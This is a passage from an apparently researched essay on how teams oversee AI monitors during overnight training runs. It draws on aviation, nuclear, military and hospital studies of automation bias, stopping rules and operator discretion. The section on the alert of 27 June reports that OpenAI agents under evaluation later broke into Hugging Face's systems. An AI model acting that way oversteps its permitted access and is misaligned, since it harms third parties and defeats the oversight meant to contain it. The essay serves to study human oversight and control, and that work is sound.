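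There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to the overnight watch. The students earned course credit and had nothing at stake. A gauge stayed in its danger zone for only ten seconds, whereas the operator has twenty minutes. The aid also gave either a definite instruction or none, so the students never had to interpret an unclear report such as "probably healthy".

An AI monitor may also be more persuasive because it can give reasons. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received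 advice to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three cases.

The group with sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored about 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians were qualified, were doing their own kind of work, and had training that should have put them on guard. This weakens the hope, which some earlier studies support, that automation bias mostly affects people who do not know the subject. However, the trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done with no advice. A team deciding whether to let its monitor give opinions would want that comparison.

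The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The operator at 2:30 a.m. is in a similar position, because agreeing with the monitor takes no work, while disagreeing means opening a laptop, pausing the job, checking that it has stopped and explaining the delay to colleagues in the morning.

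### Seeing a healthy run in a doubtful report

An operator can also conclude that a run is fine without any advice, by interpreting the evidence to fit what a healthy run usually looks like. For example, memory use may be normal and the processors busy, with only a late log out of place.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes this as a failure to notice that one piece of information conflicts with the rest. In her account, modern pilots spend much of a flight checking displays against each other, because the view outside may show nothing useful. Many cockpit displays use pictures and colours designed for quick reading, which encourages pilots to glance at them when they need to stop and think.

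One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had apparently left the autopilot in a different mode, in which "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed the number they expected, so it would have looked wrong only to someone who also checked the mode.

People can even remember supporting evidence that never existed. In the simulator study reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew scenarios that included a false engine fire message, which the other engine readings did not support. Later reviews report that every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. According to Mosier, pilots then justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire that had not been there. She calls this "phantom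 memory".

The pilots' mistake was to act, and pilots are trained to shut down a burning engine quickly. If the training-run operator obeyed a false alarm in the same way, the result would be one needless pause. The opposite mistake is more worrying. An operator who expects a healthy run might falsely remember seeing the log update, and sincerely write "log updating, looks OK" in the morning. The record of the night should therefore include what was on the screen, saved by software at the time, as well as the operator's account.

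The 1998 study also varied whether pilots expected to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. But in every group, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling responsible makes people careful, or just that careful people feel responsible. The comparison between groups was a better test of the first explanation, and it did not support it.

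Reports that openly contradict themselves seem to get more attention. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots diagnosed faults from information that sometimes conflicted. When it did, they took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, though, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant readings and made less accurate diagnoses, and conflicting information made the effect of time pressure worse. If the same is true of on-call engineers, an operator told that two sources disagree will probably investigate, and may then run out of time before finishing. The rule has to cover what happens if the checking is unfinished at the deadline, which in the example is a pause.

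### Checklists that complete themselves

If a monitor can confirm the state of a run by itself, it could also fill in the operator's checklist. Degani and Palmer tested a version of this with airline crews in *Electronic checklists* (1991). Twelve crews flew a routine four-leg trip in a simulator, and the experiment used three kinds of checklist. One was on paper. Another was electronic and required the crew to acknowledge each completed item. The third sensed the state of the aircraft and marked completed items automatically.

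*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports a simulation, apparently part of the same experiment, in which crews had to deal with a failing engine. It concludes that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on the state it shows instead of the aircraft's actual state. Crews who carried out the steps from memory had a similar problem, which counts slightly against the earlier advice to rehearse the rule aloud. A sensible compromise is for operators to memorise the trigger and read the steps.

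The engine indications were ambiguous. Later writers usually cite the finding that 75% of crews with the self-completing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. These percentages are weak evidence because they come from so few crews. If the twelve crews were split evenly, there were four in each group, so three crews shut down the wrong engine with the self-completing checklist and one did with paper. With groups that small, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time (49%) even if the checklists had no effect.

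The evidence for electronic checklists concerns a different question. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an unpublished simulator study in which Boeing found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Boeing sells these systems, so an independent study would be more convincing. The result is still plausible, because the software tracks skipped items and doesn't let pilots move past certain steps until sensors show they are complete. Myers also warns that relying on this automation can leave pilots less aware of the aircraft's state.

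Both findings could be true, because a self-completing checklist should be good at catching forgotten steps but may be bad for a crew that has yet to work out what is wrong. Report 1,203 presents the second kind of problem. If the monitor ticked "run state confirmed", the operator would have little reason to open the raw log, even though the tick would be based on the same doubtful readings as the report.

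### Repeating the check

In the earlier calculation, accepting the first passing result more than doubled the chance of clearing a faulty network card. An Air India crew at London's Heathrow Airport faced the same kind of choice in 2026 with a fuel control switch, which turns the fuel to an engine on or off and should latch in place. The switch failed to latch twice and held on the third attempt, and the pilots flew.

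They had particular reason to take the switch seriously. In June 2025, another Air India aircraft had crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, and the preliminary investigation found that both its fuel switches had moved to cutoff just after takeoff.

India's aviation regulator later found no defect in the Heathrow switch and blamed the way the crew had handled it, but the crew did not have that finding when they decided to fly. They had seen the latch fail twice and then hold, which fits a faulty latch about as well as it fits clumsy handling. Suppose a worn latch holds half the time, and a sound latch also holds half the time if the pilot pushes the switch incorrectly. The probability of two failures followed by a success is then one in eight under either explanation. On these assumptions, the third attempt gave the crew no information about which explanation was right.

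The remedy for the network card, a fixed number of tests with no failures allowed, would have worked here too if the pilot had operated the switch exactly as prescribed each time. A sound latch should then hold in every test, while a worn one would probably fail at least once.

Whether the pilots broke a rule depends on what their procedures required. If the airline required engineers to inspect any switch that failed to latch, the pilots broke that rule by departing, even though the switch turned out to be sound. If the procedures allowed any number of attempts, the pilots followed them, and the weakness was in the procedures. The regulator's finding may make future crews more willing to try a switch a third time.

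### Putting off the decision

An operator who waits for the next report puts off deciding whether to pause the run. The same choice comes up again ten minutes later, and it is easy to wait again. Repeated waiting is the hardest failure to find in the log because nobody decided at any point to let the run continue.

Waiting is also the easiest to defend, because each short delay adds little expected loss. In the earlier invented figures, an unclear report meant a 2.4% chance of a fault, and the loss from running on with a fault was 100 times the loss from a needless stop (100S). If that loss builds up evenly over eight hours, ten more minutes of running with a fault adds about 2S. Since a fault is unlikely, the expected loss is only about 0.05S from waiting but almost 1S from pausing, so anyone who compared only those two numbers would wait.

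The operator faces the same comparison at each later report. If the operator learns nothing new, the total expected cost of waiting exceeds the cost of a pause after 20 reports, which is 5:50 a.m. for someone who started waiting at 2:30 a.m. A single delay can therefore be sensible if the next report is likely to settle the matter, but repeated delays cause the harm. Sleep loss makes people slower to revise a choice that seemed to work, so it would make repeated delays more likely.

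The broader name for this pattern is plan continuation. Aircraft landings provide the best evidence of it, because the rule is explicit and pilots know it well. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety body, has promoted criteria that require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. A stable approach is one in which the aircraft is on the correct path, close to its target speed, descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and has its wheels and flaps set for landing. If any of these conditions is not met, or stops being met lower down, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

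Most flight crews land after an unstable approach. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reports that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

The pilots have none of the overnight operator's usual excuses. They are awake, there are two of them, the condition is defined by numbers on their instruments, and they have practised the action. If about 97% of crews continue anyway, a clearer trigger cannot be the whole solution for a training run either, because it only removes the excuse that the operator didn't know the rule applied.

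Pilots have understandable reasons for continuing. The runway is in sight, the speed is coming down, and they expect the approach to be stable in a few more seconds. A go-around is also risky, because it is a busy manoeuvre close to the ground that airline crews seldom fly outside a simulator. It uses fuel and delays the passengers. Colleagues have landed from worse approaches, and managers who enforce the rule weakly seem not to mind. The operator at 2:30 a.m. has several similar reasons: the log will probably start moving again, the pause command might go wrong, and the project is already late.

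The more serious reply is that the limits are too strict. If nearly every unstable approach ends in a normal landing, pilots may be right to treat the rule as advice, and a rule that almost everyone breaks needs rewriting. The Foundation partly agreed. It acknowledged in its report that many pilots did not consider the criteria realistic, and it recommended revising them.

But pilots' own experience is weak evidence that the limits are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot flies 9,000 approaches in a career, that 4% of them are unstable, and that landing from an unstable approach carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash. A pilot who never went around would land from 360 unstable approaches and still have about a 96% chance of never crashing from one. If a crash is a million times as bad as a needless go-around, then by the earlier formula a pilot should go around when the risk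 is above about one in a million. The risk in this example is 100 times that, so the rule is correct even though most pilots who ignored it would never crash as a result.

The overnight rule has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the example, about fourteen unclear reports arrive during the operator's normal sleeping hours over the fortnight, each with a 2.4% chance of coming from a faulty run. If those chances are independent, there is about a 71% chance that an operator who slept through all fourteen would miss no report from a faulty run. Most people who ignored the rule would therefore finish the run believing they had been sensible, and would pass that belief on to the next person on the rota.

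To settle whether its rule is too strict, a team therefore needs to count, over many runs, how often unclear reports came from real faults. Asking the people who have ignored the rule is not enough. Until the team has those counts, a rule that operators often ignore could be a bad one, or a good one whose benefits are rare.

### The alert of 27 June

A recent case from an AI laboratory resembles the overnight example more closely than any aviation case does. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI received a monitoring alert about a test of what the company's AI agents can do, and judged that the test did not need to stop. Weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

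The June decision broke an agreed procedure only if OpenAI had already written down that an alert of that kind must stop an evaluation. The alert, the decision and the later breach do not establish that such a rule existed. If there was no rule, or if the rule left the decision to whoever was on call, the staff used their judgement as the arrangement allowed. The later breach also makes the decision look worse than it may have looked at the time.

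The judgement could still have been poor. To assess it, we would need to know what the alert contained, what the staff checked before deciding, and how much harm they thought a continued run could do. If they weighed stopping the evaluation against spoiling a test result, continuing might have been reasonable. With a break-in at another company among the possible outcomes, they would have needed far less evidence to stop, and a vague alert might have been enough. People on call are badly placed to work that out when an alert arrives, and a rule agreed in advance is supposed to save them from having to. Whether the staff broke such a rule on 27 June depends on what stopping conditions, if any, OpenAI had written for the evaluation beforehand.

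## How much discretion to leave the operator

A team that writes stopping conditions before a run must also decide whether the person on call may waive them. In the fourteen-day example, only the team lead may do so. Some safety researchers would call that too strict, but there are also good reasons to make the rule stricter.

### Why procedures need judgement

A procedure cannot describe every situation in which it will be used, so applying it well takes skill. Dekker (2003) argues for discretion on this basis in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*. In his account of the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed a standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere. Crews on US aircraft carriers, by contrast, learned to handle new aircraft at sea without a manual and had a remarkable safety record.

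His main example is Swissair flight 111, where the smoke checklists took longer to complete than the time the crew had. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, kept to the checklists and put off the decision about fuel. All 229 people on board died.

Dekker calls the crew's position a double bind. People may cause harm either by keeping to a procedure that no longer fits or by departing from it without knowing enough, and others will blame them for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Stricter enforcement does not remove the problem, because it makes people demand more evidence before they adapt, and collecting it takes time.

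The crash is weaker evidence for discretion than it seems. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started descending at the first odd smell, because the fire would have spread too quickly. Dekker wants organisations to train operators to judge when and how to adapt, rather than have them simply improvise, but he admits that how to do this "remains elusive". One method he mentions is to teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded, which is itself a kind of rule agreed in advance.

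*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) gives more direct evidence. It analysed 38 cases in which crews at two nuclear power plants faced difficult emergencies on training simulators. Plants require crews to follow detailed written procedures in an emergency, and the researchers wanted to know how much thinking that left for the crew to do.

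The procedures left a good deal to the crews' discretion. In one scenario, crews restored the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor and then returned, as required, to an earlier procedure. Most crews noticed that some of its steps would cut off the water again, and skipped them. In another scenario, following the current procedure did not always lead crews to the one for their leak. Most of them looked for the leak anyway, using diagrams and alarm printouts.

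But crews used discretion poorly when a procedure offered it in vague terms. In a third scenario, a note allowed them to start a safety system by hand if plant conditions "degraded". Most did not realise that the decision was theirs, and the majority let conditions worsen until the plant met a more explicit criterion. In each scenario, about one crew in ten had trouble finding the source of the problem. An operator who may depart from the rule "if appropriate" could likewise fail to notice the permission or use it badly.

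Roth and colleagues chose emergencies that would be hard to handle with the procedures, so their results show that crews need judgement when procedures don't cover the situation, but not how often that happens. Each crew also had four or five trained people, including a supervisor, and all of them were awake, whereas the engineer on call for the training run has nobody to point out a mistake.

### Why the person on call should not decide alone

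One argument for a binding rule is that the operator deciding at 2:30 a.m. whether to pause the run is also the person who would have to get up and do it. The team weighed the harm of a needless pause against the harm of a missed fault before the run began, and the operator's wish to go back to sleep is not evidence that the team misjudged.

An operator can legitimately ask for a waiver if they know something the team didn't know when it wrote the rule. For example, an administrator may have announced that afternoon that the log disk would be slow overnight. Believing that the run is probably fine isn't a good enough reason, because the team already knew that most unclear reports would come from healthy runs.

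Successful departures from the written rule also make later ones easier. Dekker himself describes how each small departure that succeeds sets a new norm, from which the next is again only a small step. Suppose the limit on a log's age is 20 minutes, and on Tuesday an operator accepts one that is 25 minutes old and nothing goes wrong. On Thursday, accepting a 30-minute-old log looks like a stretch of only five minutes. After eight such steps, operators are accepting hour-old logs, although nobody ever decided to allow that.

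According to Dekker, this drift is more likely when a rule fits the worst case rather than ordinary work. Organisations add to the pressure by measuring punctuality, which is easy to count, unlike the safety they give up to achieve it. Colleagues may come to admire an unofficial shortcut as a mark of expertise.

A defender of discretion could reply that enforcing the procedure only hides operators' drift from it. In aircraft maintenance, supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but mechanics may sign to mean that they finished the job despite missing tools and too little time. If a team punishes every departure from a rule that pauses 40 healthy runs, operators may keep departing from it but record that they complied.

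The reply is right about bad rules, but that doesn't mean operators should correct them at night. An operator who thinks the 20-minute limit is too short can pause the run and propose 30 minutes the next morning, when colleagues can look at the figures. The team then has one rule that everyone knows, instead of a private limit for each person on the rota.

### The departures people remember

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. He later said that he had doubted a real attack would begin with so few missiles and had not fully trusted the new system, but that he had not been certain.

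The best reason to leave operators some discretion is that they can use knowledge the warning system lacks, as Petrov did. Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*, an opinion article about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, presents his decision as a model for organisations that let AI act on their behalf. One success is weak support for a general lesson. Petrov's job was to report to superiors, who would have made their own decision, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

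Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have been right every time. Petrov reasoned much better than that, but we can't tell that from the outcome alone.

Accident reports have the opposite bias, because they include only cases that ended badly. Dekker cites an aircraft manufacturer's study in which pilots' deviation from basic procedure was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that uneventful flights may contain just as many deviations. If pilots had deviated before eight in ten accidents and also on eight in ten uneventful flights, we could infer nothing about risk from the deviations. If they had deviated on only two in ten uneventful flights, the odds of an accident would be 16 times as high on flights with a deviation as on flights without one.

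A team that counts unclear reports should also record whether the operator followed the rule each time, including on nights when nothing went wrong.

Another reason not to apply Petrov's example directly to the overnight watch is that pausing a training run is reversible. Confirming the attack might have set off a response that nobody could undo, while an operator who pauses a run loses some hours of computing. Petrov's case supports a person's freedom to hold back from irreversible action, but it offers little support for letting a possibly broken run continue.

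### Patriot and AEGIS

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, similar air defence systems to which the two services give different amounts of authority. Both can detect an aircraft or missile, classify it and fire at it without human input, and both let a person halt an automatic engagement.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. A later review criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents, in which three people died. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft.

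In some of these incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode. It misidentified a target, and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring human confirmation is therefore weak protection if people have learned to confirm whatever the system recommends.

The Navy tended to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and the Navy warns them in training that parts of the AEGIS system can fail. In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* used AEGIS to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of an attack.

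The crew of the *Vincennes*, under pressure, overrode a machine that was right, which makes the case the counterpart to Petrov's. We can't tell from either shootdown which doctrine is safer overall, since we would need to know the number of correct decisions under each. But the two cases do show that moving authority from the machine to the crew can replace one kind of mistake with another.

Kahn and colleagues also quote a 1991 Navy training manual on what to do when a report is missing. Aircraft can identify themselves by answering an electronic query. Under the manual, if an aircraft doesn't answer, sailors should send other aircraft to look. If there is no time for that and the correct response still has not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The training-run rule also treats silence as a sign of trouble, but it calls for a pause. A rule that permits firing when an answer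 is missing needs much stronger evidence to justify it.

### Five settings and their costs

A team can give the operator a level of discretion between complete freedom and none. The table shows what each of five settings would mean at report 1,203.

| Setting | At report 1,203 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator reads the rule and decides | The tired person sets the standard |
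| Departure with a recorded reason | The operator may continue after writing down why | Reasons can become boilerplate |
| A second person's consent | The operator may continue only if a colleague agrees | Two people wake up, and the colleague may agree too easily |
| Automatic pause unless someone confirms | The run pauses at the deadline unless someone shows that it is progressing | A missed phone call stops a healthy run |
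| Interlock with no override | The run pauses whatever anyone thinks | A faulty reading stops the run, and nobody can prevent it |

Advisory procedures take the least effort, and they may suit operations where a fault does little damage. But people can come to treat even formal rules as advice. Some pilots, for example, land from unstable approaches despite rules against it.

Requiring operators to give a reason for not pausing slows them down and gives the team something to study. The form should require a fact that someone else can check, such as "According to the administrator's notice, this disk is slow until 4 a.m.," rather than an impression like "The log looks slow." Permission to continue should also expire, like any other decision not to pause.

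Requiring a second person's consent should work better than having a second person help monitor, but only under some conditions. In Skitka's experiment, adding a co-pilot to help watch the instruments did not reduce errors. She also cites research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a monitoring task as they did alone, apparently because each person tried less hard. But her co-pilots did not have to approve anything, so the experiment did not test consent.

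The benefit of consent depends on what the colleague looks at. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator would wrongly let a faulty run continue 30% of the time. If a colleague reads the raw log independently and is also wrong 30% of the time, both will be wrong in only 9% of cases. If the colleague hears only "the log is slow, I'd like to leave it" and agrees 90% of the time, both will be wrong in 27% of cases, which is barely better than the operator deciding alone. The colleague should therefore see the evidence before hearing the operator's opinion. If the colleague doesn't answer before the deadline, the operator does not have consent.

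The same applies to the team lead's power to waive the rule. A waiver should cover one condition for a stated period. If possible, the lead should give it before the night begins, because a lead woken at 2:35 is also tired and has a late project to finish.

An interlock with no override prevents all of these arguments at night, but the team then depends on the reading that triggers it. In aviation, Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from flying beyond the aircraft's safe range, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override its limits. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches effective when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them.

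Accidents involving both companies' aircraft also show that automatic protection can fail when sensors do. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447. The autopilot and the stall protection switched off because both needed the speed readings. The crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. On two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor on each. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not explained it to them properly. The two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people.

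Unclear reports are a particular problem for an interlock because they often mean that a reading is missing or wrong. An interlock that acts on every bad reading will stop many healthy runs, but one that ignores bad readings will not act when the team most needs it. Needless stops do less harm to a training run than to an aircraft.

### Devices that do not wait for an answer

Reactors, trains and ships all have devices that act when people fail to respond. The devices' time limits differ because harm develops at different speeds in each setting and because stopping is safer in some than in others.

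| Device | How long it waits | What it does then |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | No wait for a person; the control rods are in within seconds | Stops the nuclear chain reaction |
| Train vigilance device, using Germany's as an example | About 30 seconds, then about 5 seconds of warnings | Applies the brakes |
| Ship's bridge-watch alarm | 3 to 12 minutes, as set on board, then a flashing light | Sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds, alerts the master or a backup officer after 15 more, and calls other crew 90 seconds later |

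A reactor trip leaves operators the least discretion. They can shut the reactor down by hand at any time, but they cannot overrule an automatic trip. Designers usually require at least two of several sensors to agree, so that one faulty sensor neither causes a shutdown nor prevents one. People still have work to do after a trip, as at Three Mile Island, where the reactor tripped within seconds but still needed cooling.

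A train's vigilance device tests whether the driver is responding. Older designs required only that the driver hold down a pedal. In 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, Australia, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve and seven people died. A device that requires a new response every 30 seconds is harder to satisfy by accident, though a drowsy driver may learn to respond without thinking.

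The bridge-watch alarm calls more people rather than stopping the ship, because a ship drifting in a busy channel could be in more danger than a moving one. At its longest setting, it would reach the rest of the crew about 14 minutes after the officer's last response. It would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*, because her officers were awake and active on the bridge and would have reset the alarm each time while the ship continued off course.

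An automatic device therefore has to check for the right evidence. Report 1,203 requires someone to show that the run is making progress, but pressing a button marked "I'm awake" would show only that the operator had answered the phone.

### Ten minutes to answer

For the fourteen-day run, the best setting is probably an automatic pause unless someone confirms that the run should continue. A pause causes little disruption and can be reversed, and the harm usually builds slowly enough to give a person a few minutes to prevent a needless pause.

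| Time | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 2:30 a.m. | Phones the operator |
| 2:35 a.m. | Phones a backup if the operator has not answered |
| 2:40 a.m. | Pauses the run if nobody has answered |
| 2:50 a.m. | Pauses the run if nobody has entered the number of a newly completed step |
| Five minutes after any pause | Phones the cluster's administrator if the job is still running |

Answering by 2:40 means only that someone has taken charge. That person then has until 2:50 to open the raw log and copy out a step number, which the software can compare with the log. The AI monitor must not be able to enter the number itself, because the operator is supposed to be checking the monitor's assessment.

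Anyone on the rota must have a phone that rings at night, a laptop within reach and an account with permission to pause the job. Someone on a flight or at a concert cannot meet the response time limit and should hand over beforehand. If the team is monitoring an incubator, a person at home can read a second thermometer within ten minutes but cannot move the samples, so the team needs someone in the building or a device that can safely cut the heat.

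Under the earlier invented figures, the run should pause if nobody answers. Suppose the operator misses one in five of the 14 alerts that arrive during normal sleeping hours, or about three in the fortnight. The expected loss would equal about seven needless pauses if the run continued each time, compared with about three if it paused. Adding a backup who also misses one call in five would reduce unanswered alerts to about one in every two runs. This assumes that the two people miss calls independently, but a phone network failure would stop both from answering.

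Software that can check a step number hardly needs a person when the only problem is a stale log. It could look for a completed step first and phone the operator only if it found none, which would also wake the operator less often. A person is still useful when the log itself has failed, because the run might be saving its progress normally to another disk. The team can list looking at that disk as a permitted check and accept a newly saved file as confirmation that the run is progressing.

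Anyone on the team should be free to pause the run at any time, without paperwork or permission. The restrictions apply only to letting it continue. This rule suits any operation that people can quickly bring to a safe state and later resume. It would not suit landing an aircraft or performing surgery, where stopping partway can be as dangerous as continuing.

### Answering for the decision

The evidence is mixed on whether leaving operators some discretion works better when they expect to explain how they used it, as managers tend to assume. A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes how little research there is on accountability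 with automated systems.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Mosier and colleagues found no such benefit among airline pilots. Pilots may already feel accountable enough that a researcher's instruction adds little.

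*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports six experiments with 1,370 participants who worked with AI-generated text. Low accountability for checking the output led to complacency, which led people to accept false information. A heavy workload and complex tasks made the effect of low accountability worse. One experiment used 160 service employees, and the results may apply to an operator reading a monitor's fluent summary, although none of these people were on call overnight.

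Le and Kunz found that complacent people were less likely to follow wrong output if they were accountable for the results of their work. On an overnight watch, however, the outcome is a poor guide to whether an operator followed the rule, because most operators who ignore it will still find a healthy run in the morning. The team should instead ask whether they opened the raw log and what they saw there.

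An operator can also feel less responsible because a machine is involved. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a decision aid can weaken its user's sense of moral agency, and so may erode accountability. A message such as "Run 7 will continue on your authority, Dana" might counter this slightly, but a team would have to test it.

### Hand-washing under electronic monitoring

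Logging what operators open and type is also a form of electronic monitoring, and a large hospital study suggests that it would improve adherence for a while. Staats and colleagues (2017), summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. Each caregiver wore a badge that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser.

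Dispenser use rose from an average of 28.4 times per bed per day just before tracking began to 46 at launch. Workers without badges showed no change, which suggests that the badges caused the increase. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years was back to its first-month level. The researchers estimated that at this rate it would take ten years to return to its level before tracking.

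Some hospital units then stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Use in those units fell to 28.4 times a day, compared with 35 before the study. UCLA Anderson Review gives 28.4 for both this period and the days before tracking began, so one of the figures may be wrong. The drop is still striking, because people cleaned their hands less than they had before anyone watched them.

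The researchers suggest that after three years of monitoring, caregivers who once cleaned their hands because it was right had begun to do it because of the badge. Alternatively, staff may have taken the end of tracking as a sign that managers no longer cared. The summary does not say that the units that stopped were chosen at random, so they may also have differed in other ways.

Hand-washing improved for 20 months, much longer than a fourteen-day run, so a single team would probably see only the benefit. A laboratory that monitors its on-call staff for years needs someone to read the logs and talk to operators about them, and it should not stop monitoring suddenly once adherence looks good. The hospital results are also a reason to prefer an automatic pause where one is safe, because it will still work if the operator's motivation fades.

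### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

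These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A monitor for a laboratory's own training run would probably not count as high-risk, but one that acts as a safety component in a power grid could.

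Organisations that do fall under the Act will have to work out many of the details themselves. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Act offers limited operational guidance, and they turn Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for developers. They also warn that a company building on another firm's language model may not get enough technical information to prove that it complies, which makes oversight harder for whoever uses the finished system. This problem will affect many AI monitors, because few teams train their own language model to read logs.

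Article 14 gives the overseer the means to stop a system, but it does not set a level of doubt at which the overseer must use them, or a time limit for doing so. The organisation has to decide both, along with what the system should do if the overseer is asleep.

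## Training operators and testing whether the rule will be kept

Suppose the team in charge of the fourteen-day run has settled its rule, its deadlines and its automatic pause, and has explained them to the five people on the rota. All five agree that if the log is stale, they will open the raw log and pause the run if it shows no new step. Their agreement is weak evidence of what they will do at 2:30 a.m. In Skitka's experiment, students who had been told that they must check the aid still followed more than half of its wrong instructions. The team can also let operators practise with a monitor that fails, and run drills to see what the operators do.

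### Warning people about failures and letting them meet one

Training on automation is often just a warning that the system can be wrong. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared such warnings with experience. They had engineering students supervise a version of the life-support plant used in the sleep-loss experiment, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 of their students that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults, while for the rest it worked every time. In the later test, the aid's first failure was to raise no alarm for a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who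 had seen the aid fail in training.

The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses, though. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch the plant when the aid raised no alarm, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, the training used wrong diagnoses instead. People who received it later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the plant any more often when the aid reported no fault. Twenty-one percent of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

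A team should practise responding to every kind of unclear report its rule covers, because an operator who has rehearsed missing reports may still believe a monitor's explanation that a slow disk made a log stale.

The students who had only heard the warning learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of them failed to notice, compared with 18% of the others. The main advantage of training may be that the first failure happens during practice, when no run is at stake.

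### How long the lesson lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether the effect of seeing an aid make a mistake fades after a run of correct advice. They divided 88 students into four groups of 22 and gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave the wrong diagnosis used for the test. The table shows how many students followed that diagnosis.

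| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

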